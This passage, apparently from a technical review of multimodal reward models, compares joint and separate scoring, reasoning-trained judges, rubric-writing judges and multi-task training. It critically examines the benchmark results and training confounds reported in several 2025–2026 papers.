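| Molmo2-4B, separate | 57.7% | 60.8% | 41.2% | 37.6% | 54.0% |
| Molmo2-4B, joint | 62.1% | 64.3% | 52.5% | 47.1% | 64.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B, separate | 67.4% | 58.1% | 49.6% | 40.6% | 63.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B, joint | 63.6% | 64.9% | 58.8% | 47.5% | 65.1% |

Joint scoring was 7 to 11 points better than separate scoring at picking the best of four answers. With Molmo as the base model, it also did better on all four pairwise benchmarks, but with Qwen, separate scoring did better on three of them. The joint version was also trained with a different loss, which can use a whole group of answers at once, so part of its advantage on groups of four may come from the training rather than from seeing the answers together.

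The final Molmo-based model, trained on 436,000 examples, averaged 71.2% across the six benchmarks, against 69.5% for GPT-5. But GPT-5 was much better at picking the best of four answers about an image, with 87.1% against 62.5%. On videos, both models were right only about half the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

Joint scoring is also faster. With four answers to score, it was up to 3.9 times as fast as separate scoring when the answers were about a video, and about twice as fast when they were about an image. It saves time by processing the shared image or video only once, so the saving is largest when the image or video makes up most of the input. It would probably save much less time when scoring generated images, because they share only a short prompt and the model would still have to process every image. Yang and colleagues tested it only on text answers.

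They also used the reward model in GRPO, which already compares outputs in groups. Training Molmo2-4B with joint scores raised its win rate on WildVision from 54.6% to 60.2%, compared with 55.8% for separate scores. The researchers credit the direct comparison between answers. However, the Molmo-based reward model was also less accurate in their other tests when it scored answers separately, and a more accurate reward model might have helped even without comparing answers.

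### Reasoning without extra training

Jin and colleagues also tested general-purpose models on Omni-RewardBench, both with and without having them write out their reasons before giving a verdict. Reasoning first improved the weaker models, but it did little for the stronger ones and sometimes made them slightly worse.

They suggest that strong models already do enough of the reasoning internally. That is plausible, but their experiment doesn't test it. Written reasoning can also introduce errors. If a model wrongly writes that a picture contains three dogs, it may base its verdict on that number.

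### How UnifiedReward-Think learns to reason

Reasoning may help more if a model is trained to do it. In *Unified Multimodal Chain-of-Thought Reward Model through Reinforcement Fine-Tuning*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), several of whom had worked on the original UnifiedReward, trained it to reason before comparing two outputs. Their main difficulty was a lack of examples, because existing preference data rarely includes detailed reasoning, which takes people a long time to write.

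The researchers first had GPT-4o reason about 5,000 pairs of generated images and choose a winner from each. They kept its reasoning only when the choice matched the dataset's label, then trained UnifiedReward to reproduce this text with the usual language-model loss.

The reasoning has a fixed structure. The model scores both outputs out of 10 on several qualities, adds up the scores and names the winner. In one example, the caption describes a woman with long blonde hair and a green blouse turning on a tap. The model writes that the woman in the first video has dark hair and that no water is visible. It gives that video 5 for matching the caption, 4 for coherence over time and 6 for realism, a total of 15. The second video gets 9 for each quality and wins with 27. The prompt suggests these qualities but lets the model add others, whereas some newer reward models write a full rubric for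 each prompt.

The next stage extended this reasoning to all four of UnifiedReward's tasks. The model reasoned about roughly 100,000 comparisons of generated images, generated videos, and answers about images and videos. The researchers kept the responses with correct verdicts and trained the model on them, a method called rejection sampling. The model learned to judge videos and text answers from its own reasoning, without more examples from GPT-4o.

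A correct verdict doesn't guarantee good reasoning, though. With only two options, a model that guesses is right half the time, so some faulty reasoning probably passed the filter. Wang and colleagues argue that adding up scores ties the verdict to the reasoning, but a model can score an image wrongly for realism and still pick the right winner.

The last stage used GRPO on the comparisons that the model had got wrong. For each one, it wrote eight responses. As with LLaVA-Critic-R1, the reward depended on layout and verdict, but here the two counted equally: 1 point for the required layout and 1 for a verdict that matched the label. GRPO then compares each reward *r*i with the rest of the group:

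$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r)}{\operatorname{std}(r)}$$

Suppose all eight responses have the right layout but only two have the right verdict. Those two get a reward of 2 and the others get 1, so the average is 1.25. Subtracting the average from each reward and dividing by the standard deviation of about 0.43 gives the correct responses an advantage of 1.73 and the incorrect ones −0.58. Training therefore makes the reasoning in the two correct responses more likely.

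Training only on the model's mistakes saves computation, because the model has little to learn from pairs it already judges correctly. But any mislabelled pairs are then likely to make up a larger share of the training data, because a correct judgment of a mislabelled pair counts as a mistake. This stage would then reward the model for choosing the wrong output.

### Accuracy with and without written reasoning

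The table shows accuracy without ties after each stage. For VL-RewardBench, it gives the category average. The "verdict only" version is a control that was trained with GRPO directly from UnifiedReward and never learned to write reasons.

| Model | VL-RewardBench | GenAI-Bench images | GenAI-Bench videos | VideoGen-RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UnifiedReward | 66.6% | 70.9% | 77.2% | 79.3% |
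| GRPO, verdict only | 67.4% | 71.3% | 78.4% | 79.5% |
| After copying GPT-4o's reasoning | 66.0% | 68.6% | 75.3% | 76.8% |
| After rejection sampling | 69.3% | 72.0% | 78.9% | 79.7% |
| UnifiedReward-Think, with reasoning | 72.3% | 72.5% | 82.3% | 80.5% |
| UnifiedReward-Think, direct answer | 71.3% | 71.9% | 81.6% | 79.9% |

Training the model to copy GPT-4o's reasoning made it less accurate on every test. It had learned the format, but its reasoning did not yet improve its judgments. It became more accurate than the original model only after it had trained on its own correct reasoning.

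The finished model beats UnifiedReward by 5.7 points on VL-RewardBench and 5.1 on GenAI-Bench videos, but by only 1.6 on GenAI-Bench images and 1.2 on VideoGen-RewardBench. The gain from reasoning therefore varied across generation tasks, and even between the two video tests.

Wang and colleagues also claim that learning to reason improves the model's direct answers. When UnifiedReward-Think gives a verdict without reasoning first, it scores 0.6 to 1.0 points lower and still beats UnifiedReward on all four tests. But it also had more training than UnifiedReward, some of it on new data, so this comparison alone doesn't support the claim.

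The verdict-only control is a better comparison. UnifiedReward-Think's direct answers beat it by 3.9 points on VL-RewardBench and 3.2 on GenAI-Bench videos, which suggests that practising reasoning helps, but the leads on the other two tests are only 0.6 and 0.4 points. The control also skipped the two supervised stages, so some of the larger gains could come from the extra training. A control that went through all the same stages without written reasons would settle this.

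When ties count, UnifiedReward-Think's direct answers are less accurate than the original UnifiedReward's on all three generation tests. On GenAI-Bench videos, for example, accuracy fell from 60.7% to 57.8%. The verdict-only control fell further, to 56.7%, so reasoning is probably not the cause. The new training data contained no ties, which may have made both models less likely to declare one. Because the data lacked ties, the researchers also report no results with ties for the version that writes out its reasoning.

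Direct answers may be the better choice for a developer who needs millions of judgments, because written reasoning adds at most a point here and requires the model to produce several paragraphs for each pair. The reasoning is still useful for checking a verdict, since a person can compare the stated hair colour or number of dogs with the picture.

### Learning to reason without GPT-4o's examples

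Jin and colleagues used reinforcement learning (GRPO), rather than examples from a stronger model, to train Omni-RewardModel-R1 to reason. They started from Qwen2.5-VL-7B and used 10,000 pairs from Omni-RewardData, about 3% of the dataset. For each pair, the model wrote six responses, each an explanation followed by a choice. The reward depended on whether the choice matched the dataset's label.

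The model scored 60.18% on Omni-RewardBench with ties, up from 55.77% for its base model, and 69.71% without ties, up from 67.39%. Part of the larger gain with ties may come from the model choosing "tie" less often. On generated videos, for example, accuracy rose from 47.83% to 58.22% with ties but fell from 64.59% to 62.02% without them.

On the seven tasks both models can judge, the scalar version, Omni-RewardModel-BT, scored 64.81% with ties, 4.6 points above the reasoning model. This might suggest that reasoning is worse than scoring. The scalar model's overall score of 65.36% also includes two tasks involving sound, which the reasoning model cannot judge.

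This lead doesn't show which method is better. The scalar model had about 317,000 training pairs, more than 30 times as many as the other model, and started from MiniCPM-o-2.6 instead of Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Its tie threshold gave it a further advantage. Isolating the effect of reasoning would require training the same base model on the same pairs with both methods.

### Seeing the picture correctly

Reasoning helps little if the reward model misreads the image. Su, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling* that training on human preferences makes such misreadings more likely. They use "visual reasoning" to mean recognising which object has which property, where objects are and how many there are, rather than writing explanations.

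Their tests give the reward model one image and two captions, one of which is wrong. For example, the picture might show a black mug with red liquid, while the wrong caption describes a red mug with black liquid. The model scores each caption with the image and should score the correct one higher. Because the image stays the same, its beauty cannot affect the result. The table compares the average over eight such tests with accuracy on ImageRewardDB, a dataset of human preferences between generated images. Chance is 50% in both columns.

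| Model | Human preferences | Choosing the right caption |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 56.6% | 89.4% |
| HPSv3, trained from Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 66.8% | 76.5% |
| UnifiedReward | 60.0% | 77.2% |
| UnifiedReward-Think | 53.6% | 69.6% |
| Qwen3-2B | 55.3% | 85.4% |
| Qwen3-2B, trained on preferences | 66.3% | 78.4% |
| Qwen3-2B, trained on preferences and captions | 66.3% | 85.3% |

Preference training made HPSv3 about 10 points better at predicting what people like and 13 points worse at matching captions to images. Su and colleagues found the same trade-off when they trained the much smaller Qwen3-2B. Changing fewer of the model's weights helped only slightly, and averaging the original and trained weights didn't help.

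They blame the preference data. In an ordinary pair, the image that fits the prompt better may also be sharper or more attractive, so a model can often pick the winner from its looks. Their solution, CrossPairs, uses the same format as the tests, with one image, a correct caption and an incorrect one. The reward for image *x* and caption *c* can be split into a part *a* that depends only on the image and a part *m* that depends on how well the two match:

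$$r(x, c) = a(x) + m(x, c)$$

When both captions go with the same image, *a*(*x*) cancels out of the difference that the Bradley-Terry loss uses:

$$r(x, c_w) - r(x, c_l) = m(x, c_w) - m(x, c_l)$$

The model can therefore reduce its loss only by getting better at matching captions to images. The researchers made about 37,000 of these pairs from existing datasets, for example by swapping "left" and "right" or changing a count by one. They mixed these with about 120,000 ordinary preference pairs.

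Adding CrossPairs raised caption accuracy from 78.4% to 85.3%, almost back to the level of the untrained model, without lowering preference accuracy. The resulting reward model also did well in best-of-N selection. Some of the caption gain may come from practising the test format, and the gain was uneven. Accuracy on one counting test rose from 59.0% to 71.7%, well above the untrained model's 60.4%, but accuracy on a test of spatial relations fell from 78.9% to 74.5%, further below the untrained model's 87.3%.

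UnifiedReward-Think's low scores in the table are weak evidence of whether reasoning helps, because it learned only to compare two outputs. Su and colleagues had it rate each image and caption separately, and it sometimes failed to give a usable rating. The original UnifiedReward learned to give single scores but still reached only 60.0% on human preferences. Su and colleagues suggest that its whole-number ratings are too coarse, which would also help explain why the general-purpose models did so badly at scoring outputs separately. They left UnifiedReward-Think out of their best-of-N and reinforcement learning experiments because it needs a second image to compare against.

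## Can the model write its own criteria for each prompt?

A reward model can write a rubric for each prompt, usually a short list of criteria, sometimes weighted, and then judge outputs against it. Models trained to do this tend to be a few points more accurate at judging generated images than models that use the same criteria for every prompt. It is less clear whether the criteria determine the verdict or only justify one the model would have reached without them.

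### Why one checklist does not fit every prompt

Later developers describe UnifiedReward-Think as using a fixed checklist, although it can add criteria of its own. A fixed checklist works badly when it leaves out something the prompt depends on. For example, a poster needs legible text, and a portrait needs plausible anatomy. An edited image should usually keep its original background, which doesn't apply to an image made from scratch.

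*RubricRM* (Kan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used Gemini 3.1 Pro to write rubrics for about 62,500 pairs of generated or edited images. Text accuracy made up only 1.9% of the criteria for generated images, but it averaged 32% of the weight in the rubrics that included it. Anatomy and pose made up 9.6% of the criteria, with an average weight of 28%. For edited images, the most common type of criterion was preserving the original picture. A checklist with fixed weights would give text either too much weight in most images or too little in posters.

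### From a rubric to a score

In one of Kan and colleagues' examples, the instruction is to turn a picture of a toy airplane into a kindergarten poster, with a title at the top, a fact on the left, a safety message on the right and a question at the bottom. Their model, RubricRM, wrote three criteria and scored two posters from 0 to 4 on each.

| Criterion | Weight | Poster A | Poster B |
|---|---|---|---|
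| Text accuracy and placement | 40% | 4 | 4 |
| Style suited to a kindergarten | 30% | 4 | 3 |
| Preserving the toy airplane | 30% | 4 | 2 |
| Weighted total | | 4.00 | 3.10 |

The total is the sum of each score *s*i multiplied by its weight *w*i. For poster B:

$$S = \sum_i w_i s_i = 0.4 \times 4 + 0.3 \times 3 + 0.3 \times 2 = 3.10$$

Poster A wins, and no other weights could make it lose, because it scores at least as high on every criterion.

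Poster B lost two points for the airplane because stray labels reading "Black" pointed to the propeller and wings. Those labels are also incorrect text, but the model gave the poster full marks for text. Taking two points off there as well would have lowered its total to 2.30. The total therefore depends on which criteria the model counts a flaw under, as well as on the weights.

### Learning to write criteria

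*Unified Personalized Reward Model for Vision Generation* introduced UnifiedReward-Flex in February 2026. The model combines fixed criteria with ones it writes for each prompt. It always judges images on three dimensions, which are fit to the prompt, visual quality and aesthetics. It first works out what the prompt requires, then writes specific criteria under each dimension and adds further dimensions if needed. For a prompt about a child healing a wounded kirin, a mythical creature, it adds "Narrative & Interaction" because the picture has to tell a story. For a video with a lot of physical contact, it adds a dimension for action and physics. It chooses a winner in each dimension and then an overall winner.

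The criteria have no explicit weights, so the model sets their relative importance implicitly. In one example, the prompt asks for a video of a woman pouring water from a kettle while the camera stays still. The first video looks realistic, but the camera moves. The second keeps the camera still, but the water looks like gel. On four criteria for fit to the prompt, starting with the camera, the first video scores 1, 9, 6 and 7, and the second scores 9, 1, 4 and 3. The model favours the first. If the camera criterion had more than about 37% of the weight and the other three shared the rest equally, the second would score higher on fit to the prompt. Someone who needs a still camera might well weight it that heavily.

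The developers started from a version of UnifiedReward-Think and trained it to reproduce 90,000 evaluations written by GPT-5.2, half of images and half of videos. They then used DPO on pairs of the model's own evaluations instead of pairs of images. To make each pair, the model evaluated the same two outputs twice. If only one evaluation chose the output that people preferred, DPO favoured that evaluation. If both did, GPT-5.2 chose the one with better reasoning, and people checked its choice. The developers discarded pairs in which both evaluations were wrong.

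The model only beat UnifiedReward-Think on all four tests after the second stage of training, DPO. After the first stage, in which it learned to copy GPT-5.2's evaluations, it was still less accurate on three of them. On GenAI-Bench videos, for example, it scored 79.4% after the first stage and 82.5% after DPO, compared with 80.3% for UnifiedReward-Think. Leaving out the cases where both evaluations were correct lowered accuracy by 0.8 to 1.9 points, so training on the quality of the reasoning seems to help even when the verdict is already right. But the developers did not train a version with fixed criteria on the same data, so their results do not show how much the flexible criteria contributed.

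"Personalized" in the paper's title does not refer to individual users. The model receives a prompt and two images or videos but no information about the user, so two people with opposite tastes would get the same verdict. Its training labels also come from general preference datasets.

RubricRM's rubrics are more explicit. Besides the criteria, they give weights that add up to 100% and rules for what each score means. Kan and colleagues trained the model to imitate Gemini 3.1 Pro's rubrics and scores. They told Gemini which image people had preferred before it wrote each rubric, and discarded any rubric whose totals favoured the other image. They did this so that Gemini's mistakes in comparing the images would not limit the quality of the training data. They trained separate models for generated and edited images, so RubricRM is not a unified reward model.

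### Learning to apply criteria

A good rubric is of little use if the model scores the images wrongly. Kan and colleagues therefore added a GRPO stage in which RubricRM receives one of Gemini's rubrics and only has to supply the scores. The reward compares the gap between the two images on each criterion with the gap in Gemini's scores:

$$R = \sum_i w_i\, b_i\, \phi_i, \qquad b_i = 1 - \frac{|\Delta_i^{\text{model}} - \Delta_i^{\text{Gemini}}|}{8}$$

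Δ is the first image's score minus the second's, and *b*i is higher when the two gaps are closer. The factor φ*i* is 1 if the model and Gemini agree on which image did better on that criterion, 0.6 if only one of them calls a tie, and 0.1 if they pick different winners.

In one training example, the prompt asks for an overhead shot of a writer. One criterion, with a weight of 30%, is how well the images depict the theme. Gemini scored the two images 4 and 2, but the model scored them 2 and 3. The gaps are 2 and −1, so *b* is 1 − 3/8, or 0.625, and the disagreement over which image is better reduces it to 0.0625. This criterion therefore adds only about 0.02 to the reward, out of a possible 0.30. The model chose the right image overall, so a reward based only on the final choice would not have penalized this error, but here the total reward is 0.63.

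This stage trains the model to score with a given rubric, so it does not directly improve the rubrics the model writes. It raised accuracy by 0.2 to 2.2 points across six tests and two model sizes. Most of the improvement came from copying Gemini's rubrics and scores.

A model can also write its own criteria when it scores outputs one at a time. In *Think Before You Score*, Bai, Tang and colleagues (2026) trained a single model, the Thinking Reward Model (TRM), to do this for both generated and edited images. In both tasks, TRM writes specific yes-or-no questions, answers them, summarises the answers under three dimensions and gives a final score. Two of the dimensions, fit to the prompt and visual quality, are shared. The third is aesthetics for generated images and consistency with the original for edited ones.

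Another AI model wrote the rubrics and scores that TRM learned from, about 20,000 for generated images and 28,000 for edited ones. Human experts reviewed the rubrics for gaps and repetition, and corrected the scores. TRM then trained on about 4,000 pairs of images, one preferred and one rejected. It scored each image eight times, without the other image as input.

Bai and colleagues first based the reward on the Bradley-Terry formula, but a wider gap between the two images' scores always gave a higher reward, so the model's scores drifted towards the ends of the scale. Their final reward, which they call PD-GRPO, is 1 if a score falls on the correct side of the other image's average by a set margin, and 0 otherwise. If the rejected image averages 0.60 and the margin is 0.05, scoring the preferred image 0.70 or 0.95 gives the same reward, so the model gains nothing by widening the gap further.

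TRM writes its questions after seeing the image, so its questions may differ between two images for the same prompt. This lets it check for an unexpected flaw, such as an extra finger, but could also make the two images' scores less comparable.

### Giving criteria to an untrained judge

Rubrics can also help a general-purpose model without any further training. *Auto-Rubric as Reward* (Tian, Liu and colleagues, 2026) extracts criteria from as few as 100 pairs of images labelled with human preferences. A vision-language model writes several rubrics explaining why people preferred one image in each pair. A separate call checks whether each rubric supports the human choice, and the model revises those that fail, up to five times. About 87% pass on the first attempt. A language model then merges the rubrics that pass into one checklist.

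The judge uses the same merged checklist for every prompt in a task, although the paper calls these rubrics prompt-specific. The checklist for generated images has ten themes, including lighting, anatomy and legible text. On the text-to-image part of Multimodal RewardBench 2 (MMRB2), which has 1,000 expert-labelled pairs per task, this checklist still raised Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy from 57.6% to 62.7% and Gemini 3.1 Pro's from 75.1% to 78.9%. Part of the benefit of rubrics may therefore come from having explicit criteria, whether or not they are specific to the prompt.

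For understanding tasks, a rubric can include facts that a correct answer should contain. *Visual Preference Optimization with Rubric Rewards* (Yu, Hong and colleagues, 2026) uses leading reasoning models to write a checklist for each question about an image. Each item has a criterion, a reference answer taken from the image and a weight from 1 to 3. The judge scores an answer on each item three times, giving 0, 0.5 or 1, and the median scores go into a weighted total.

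The table shows the accuracy of Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B, without retraining, on five benchmarks of text answers. Ties are excluded.

| Benchmark | Ordinary prompt | Reasoning first | With a rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multimodal RewardBench | 75.82% | 72.49% | 82.06% |
| VL-RewardBench | 65.52% | 60.22% | 73.54% |
| MLLM-as-a-Judge | 70.74% | 70.20% | 69.13% |
| VisionArena | 74.08% | 72.17% | 75.50% |
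| WildVision | 72.50% | 70.83% | 73.92% |
| Average | 71.73% | 69.18% | 74.83% |

The rubrics brought the average close to GPT-5.4's 74.91%. But the gains were large on only two benchmarks, and accuracy fell on MLLM-as-a-Judge. On each of the two arena benchmarks, the gain was about 17 pairs out of 1,200. With the larger Qwen3-VL-32B, reasoning with rubrics averaged only 0.6 points higher than reasoning without them.

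The judge did not write these rubrics itself. Stronger models may have given it information about what the image shows, so some of the improvement could come from that information rather than from having explicit criteria.

### Accuracy on generated images

The table compares reward models that write their own criteria against UnifiedReward-Think and against Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had no rubric. The TRM figures come from Bai and colleagues, and the others come from Kan and colleagues.

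| Judge | MMRB2, text-to-image | GenAI-Bench images |
|---|---|---|
| UnifiedReward-Think-9B | 65.5% | 72.8% |
| UnifiedReward-Flex-8B | 69.2% | 73.4% |
| RubricRM-Gen-9B | 72.0% | 74.1% |
| TRM-9B | 67.9% | 71.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 74.4% | 73.9% |

RubricRM leads UnifiedReward-Think by 6.5 points on MMRB2 but by only 1.3 on GenAI-Bench. Both models start from Qwen3.5-9B, so the base model does not explain the difference. The training data might explain it, since RubricRM was trained on Gemini's evaluations and judges only generated images. Its lead over UnifiedReward-Flex on GenAI-Bench is about 12 pairs out of 1,700.

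TRM's figures probably overstate its accuracy because they leave out pairs to which it gave equal scores. Its accuracy on edited images in MMRB2 was only 58.2%, against 75.4% for RubricRM's editing model. Scoring images separately probably explains part of this gap. Before training, Qwen3.5-9B got 30.9% on these edits when it scored them separately and 64.4% when it compared them. The 30.9% is far below chance, which suggests that equal scores counted as errors.

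### Do the criteria decide the verdict?

A model that writes its own criteria could choose them to suit an image it already prefers. RubricRM receives both images before it writes the rubric, so it could give more weight to that image's strengths. Its training may make this more likely, because Gemini was told which image should win when it wrote the example rubrics.

Kan and colleagues reply that the human label determines the preference, so Gemini's biases can affect only which criteria are chosen and how detailed they are. That protects the training labels, but it does not show that the trained model bases its decisions on its rubric. Kan and colleagues also warn that the rubrics are not guaranteed to explain what caused a decision.

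A rubric can also leave out the most important flaw. None of the ten themes in Tian and colleagues' checklist for generated images covers whether the picture shows what the prompt requested. The judge also receives the prompt, so it may still detect a missing object without the checklist's help.

To see what the rubrics add, Kan and colleagues trained a version of RubricRM on the same pairs with only the human label as the target. It was less accurate than the version trained on rubrics in 11 of 12 comparisons. On generated images, the gap was 1.9 to 5.1 points. But removing the rubrics also removed Gemini's written analysis and scores, so the experiment does not separate the effect of choosing criteria from the effect of reasoning in general. Training on Gemini's analysis with one fixed set of criteria would be a better comparison.

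RubricRM's criteria are fairly consistent. When it wrote five rubrics for the same images and instruction, their criteria had an average similarity of 0.76 for generation and 0.80 for editing, compared with about 0.6 for different instructions. But even consistent criteria could be justifications for a verdict the model reached some other way. When Gemini, Claude and GPT models wrote rubrics for the same pairs and human labels, their criteria overlapped by only about half. Kan and colleagues point out that different valid criteria can support the same preference, so a plausible rubric that supports the right verdict is weak evidence that the model used those criteria to reach it.

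Tian and colleagues gave the same judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, rubrics written by different models. On HPDv3, a large dataset of human preferences between images, it scored 75.9% without a rubric, 77.5% with one from Qwen3-VL-8B, 78.3% with one from GPT-5 and 79.2% with its own. Even a rubric from a much weaker model therefore helps. The ranking of the three rubrics is less certain, because Gemini's score with its own rubric differed by 0.9 points between this experiment and the paper's main test.

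Their tests of image order show that the checklist often does not determine the verdict. With the checklist, Qwen3-VL-8B was right on 86.0% of pairs in the original order but only 54.4% with the images swapped, so its choice must have changed on at least 31.6% of pairs even though the images and criteria were the same. Without the checklist, the accuracy gap between the two orders was 34.6 points. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the checklist reduced the gap from 30.2 to 27.8 points. Adding human explanations of preferences from the benchmark's training data reduced the gap to about 9 or 10 points for all three models tested.

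A more direct test would be to corrupt the rubric, for example by reversing its weights or replacing it with one written for an unrelated prompt. If the verdict depends on the criteria, accuracy should fall sharply. Neither Kan and colleagues nor Tian and colleagues report such a test.

Developers can also have the model write its criteria before it sees any outputs, so that it cannot tailor them to a favourite. Yu and colleagues do this for text answers, basing each checklist on the image, the question and, if the dataset has a trustworthy one, the human reference answer. But such a rubric cannot anticipate every flaw. A checklist written from the poster instruction alone would probably cover the title and the safety message, but not labels reading "Black" on the propeller.

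## Does learning several judging tasks improve each of them?

Learning several judging tasks together improves some of them, but part of the benefit comes from having more data. UnifiedReward performs each of its four judging tasks better after training on all of them than after training on that task alone. When the total amount of data is about the same, only its judgments of text answers about images improve clearly. In Omni-Reward's experiments, training on one kind of text answer helped the model judge other kinds, but training only on generated images and videos made it worse at judging text.

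Wang and colleagues had two reasons to expect training on each of UnifiedReward's tasks to improve the others. First, a model that understands images better should be better at checking whether a generated image matches its caption. For example, to judge a picture generated from the caption "two cats on a red sofa", the model has to count the cats and recognise the colour of the sofa. It also has to count the cats to check an answer to the question "How many cats are there?" Second, a model that can judge images should be better at judging the frames of a video.

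### Adding tasks to UnifiedReward

To test this, the developers trained LLaVA-OneVision-7B on one, two and all four tasks. In the table below, "other task" means adding the other task in the same medium, and "other medium" means adding the same task in the other medium. For answers about images, for example, "other task" adds generated images and "other medium" adds answers about videos. The figures for generated images and videos exclude ties.

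| Output to judge (test) | Base model | One task | Plus other task | Plus other medium | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers about images (VL-RewardBench, overall) | 29.6% | 47.4% | 50.4% | 52.7% | 66.1% |
| Answers about videos (ShareGPTVideo) | 48.2% | 74.2% | 78.6% | 76.6% | 84.0% |
| Generated images (GenAI-Bench) | 53.2% | 64.0% | 65.9% | 67.6% | 70.9% |
| Generated videos (GenAI-Bench) | 51.4% | 69.4% | 71.6% | 73.6% | 77.2% |
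| Generated videos (VideoGen-RewardBench) | 50.2% | 62.4% | 64.9% | 70.7% | 79.3% |

Adding a second task always helped, by 1.9 to 8.3 points, and training on all four helped most. For every task except judging answers about videos, the more useful addition was the same task in the other medium. This may be because judging generated images has more in common with judging generated videos than with judging answers about images, but the amount of data could also explain most of the pattern. The two generation tasks have nearly 70,000 examples each and the two understanding tasks about 50,000, and adding the larger dataset helped more in every case except on VL-RewardBench.

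Most of the gain on VL-RewardBench came from the hallucination category, where accuracy was 38.3% for the model trained only on image understanding and 78.4% for the model trained on all tasks. Accuracy rose less on general requests, from 47.6% to 60.6%, and on reasoning, from 54.5% to 60.5%. A score of 38.3% is worse than guessing, so the first model probably had a bias that led it to wrong answers, such as a preference for more detailed descriptions. More varied training may have removed that bias without making the model any better at recognizing what is in a picture.

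As with the final UnifiedReward model, the overall scores on this benchmark don't match the averages of the category scores. Those averages are 46.8% for training on image understanding alone, 53.5% with generated images added, 55.1% with answers about videos added and 66.5% for training on all the tasks. Adding generated images improved the category average by 6.7 points, compared with 3.0 points for the overall score.

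The scores for judging answers about videos are probably too high for every model trained on ShareGPTVideo, because the test pairs come from the same dataset. That doesn't explain why adding other datasets raised the score further, from 74.2% to 84.0%.

### Training on one task and testing on the others

The developers also tested each single-task model on the other tasks. These results are better evidence of transfer because the model's training data contained no examples of those tasks.

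| Training data | Answers about images | Answers about videos | Generated images | Generated videos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 29.6% | 48.2% | 53.2% | 50.2% |
| Answers about images | 47.4% | 61.5% | 61.8% | 52.5% |
| Generated images | 41.0% | 55.8% | 64.0% | 55.2% |
| Answers about videos | 40.2% | 74.2% | 57.5% | 57.8% |
| Generated videos | 36.0% | 62.7% | 60.2% | 62.4% |
| All four | 66.1% | 84.0% | 70.9% | 79.3% |

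The paper labels the last column "GenAI Video", but the scores for the base model, the video generation model and UnifiedReward match those it reports elsewhere for VideoGen-RewardBench. On GenAI-Bench, the same three models scored 51.4%, 69.4% and 77.2%.

Every kind of training improved every kind of judging. The results support the first part of the hypothesis particularly well. Training on answers about images raised accuracy on generated images by 8.6 points, about 80% of the gain from training on generated images. The second part has weaker support. Training on generated images raised accuracy on generated videos by 5.0 points, less than the 7.6 points from training on answers about videos, so training on video seems to have mattered more than training on judging images.

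A simpler explanation for some of this transfer is that the model learned how to compare two outputs and give a verdict. The base model was close to chance on three of the four tests, so it may not have known how to do this. Any of the four datasets could teach that skill, which would carry over to the other tasks even if the model understood images no better than before. But the model probably learned something about images too, because training on answers about images helped almost four times as much with generated images as with generated videos. If it had learned only how to compare outputs, the gains should be more even.

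### More variety or just more data?

UnifiedReward was trained on about 236,000 examples, three to five times as many as any single-task model. To rule out an advantage from longer training, the developers retrained the single-task models for as many steps as UnifiedReward. The extra steps raised their accuracy by only 0.7 to 1.6 points, leaving them 5.9 to 17.1 points behind UnifiedReward.

Wang and colleagues conclude that UnifiedReward's lead is not merely due to more data or longer training. The experiment supports this for longer training but not for more data, because the single-task models got their extra steps by repeating the same examples. The image understanding model, for example, made nearly five passes through its 50,000 examples for each pass UnifiedReward made through its own data, but it still had far fewer different examples to learn from.

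Another of their experiments gives a better indication, although they designed it to study the balance between tasks. They trained models on smaller mixtures of the four tasks, some close in size to the single-task datasets. The 40,000-example mixture has 10,000 examples of each task, the 120,000-example mixture has 30,000 of each, and the 70,000-example mixture has 10,000 examples of generated videos and 20,000 of each other task.

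| Test | One task only | Mix of 40,000 | Mix of 70,000 | Mix of 120,000 | All 236,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VL-RewardBench | 47.4% (50,000 examples) | 58.1% | 60.2% | 61.8% | 66.1% |
| ShareGPTVideo | 74.2% (about 50,000) | 73.0% | 74.3% | 77.1% | 84.0% |
| GenAI-Bench images | 64.0% (69,000) | 62.1% | 64.9% | 66.9% | 70.9% |
| GenAI-Bench videos | 69.4% (67,000) | 71.5% | 71.0% | 72.9% | 77.2% |

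The model trained on the smallest mixture beat the single-task model by 10.7 points on VL-RewardBench, despite having less training data overall and only a fifth as many examples of answers about images. More data cannot explain the gain, so the variety of tasks must have helped, whether by improving the model's understanding of images or by correcting a bias in its judgments.

Judging of generated images did not improve in the same way. The smallest mixture scored 62.1%, compared with 64.0% for training on generated images alone. It had only 10,000 examples of generated images, so a slightly lower score is not surprising. The 70,000-example mixture is closer in size to the single-task training set, and it scored 64.9%. Replacing about 49,000 examples of generated images with examples of other tasks therefore made little difference. Mixing tasks also made little difference to judging answers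 about videos, where that mixture and the single-task model are 0.1 points apart.

The models trained on task mixtures scored about two points higher than the single-task model on generated videos. If this column is also mislabelled and shows VideoGen-RewardBench, the single-task score to compare against is 62.4%, and the lead is much larger. But only 10,000 of the single-task model's 67,000 training examples are comparisons, and the rest are scores for single videos. The test involves choosing the better of two videos, so the mixtures may have helped mainly by adding more comparisons to the training data.

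LLaVA-Critic also helps test whether more data of the same kind would have been enough. It started from the same base model as the single-task model but was trained on all 113,000 of its image understanding examples, while the single-task model used 50,000 of them. In Wang and colleagues' tests on VL-RewardBench, LLaVA-Critic had a category average of 46.6% and the single-task model 46.8%. The model trained on both answers about images and generated images used a similar amount of data, about 119,000 examples, and scored 53.5%. Different teams trained these models, so other differences could contribute to the gap. *MSRL* (Wang, Huo and colleagues, 2026) reports a higher category average for LLaVA-Critic, 50.7%, which is still below 53.5%.

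The amount of data also matters. Training on the full dataset instead of the 120,000-example mixture raised accuracy by 4.0 to 6.9 points, although both cover the same four tasks. On every test except VL-RewardBench, the extra data probably accounts for much of UnifiedReward's lead over the single-task models.

### When tasks compete

Adding data for other tasks can also make a model worse at a task with few examples. The developers kept the number of generated video examples at 10,000 and increased the number for each of the other three tasks from 10,000 to 20,000 and then 30,000. Accuracy on generated videos fell from 71.5% to 71.0% and then 69.8%, while accuracy rose by 2.9 points on answers about videos, 3.9 on generated images and 3.4 on VL-RewardBench.

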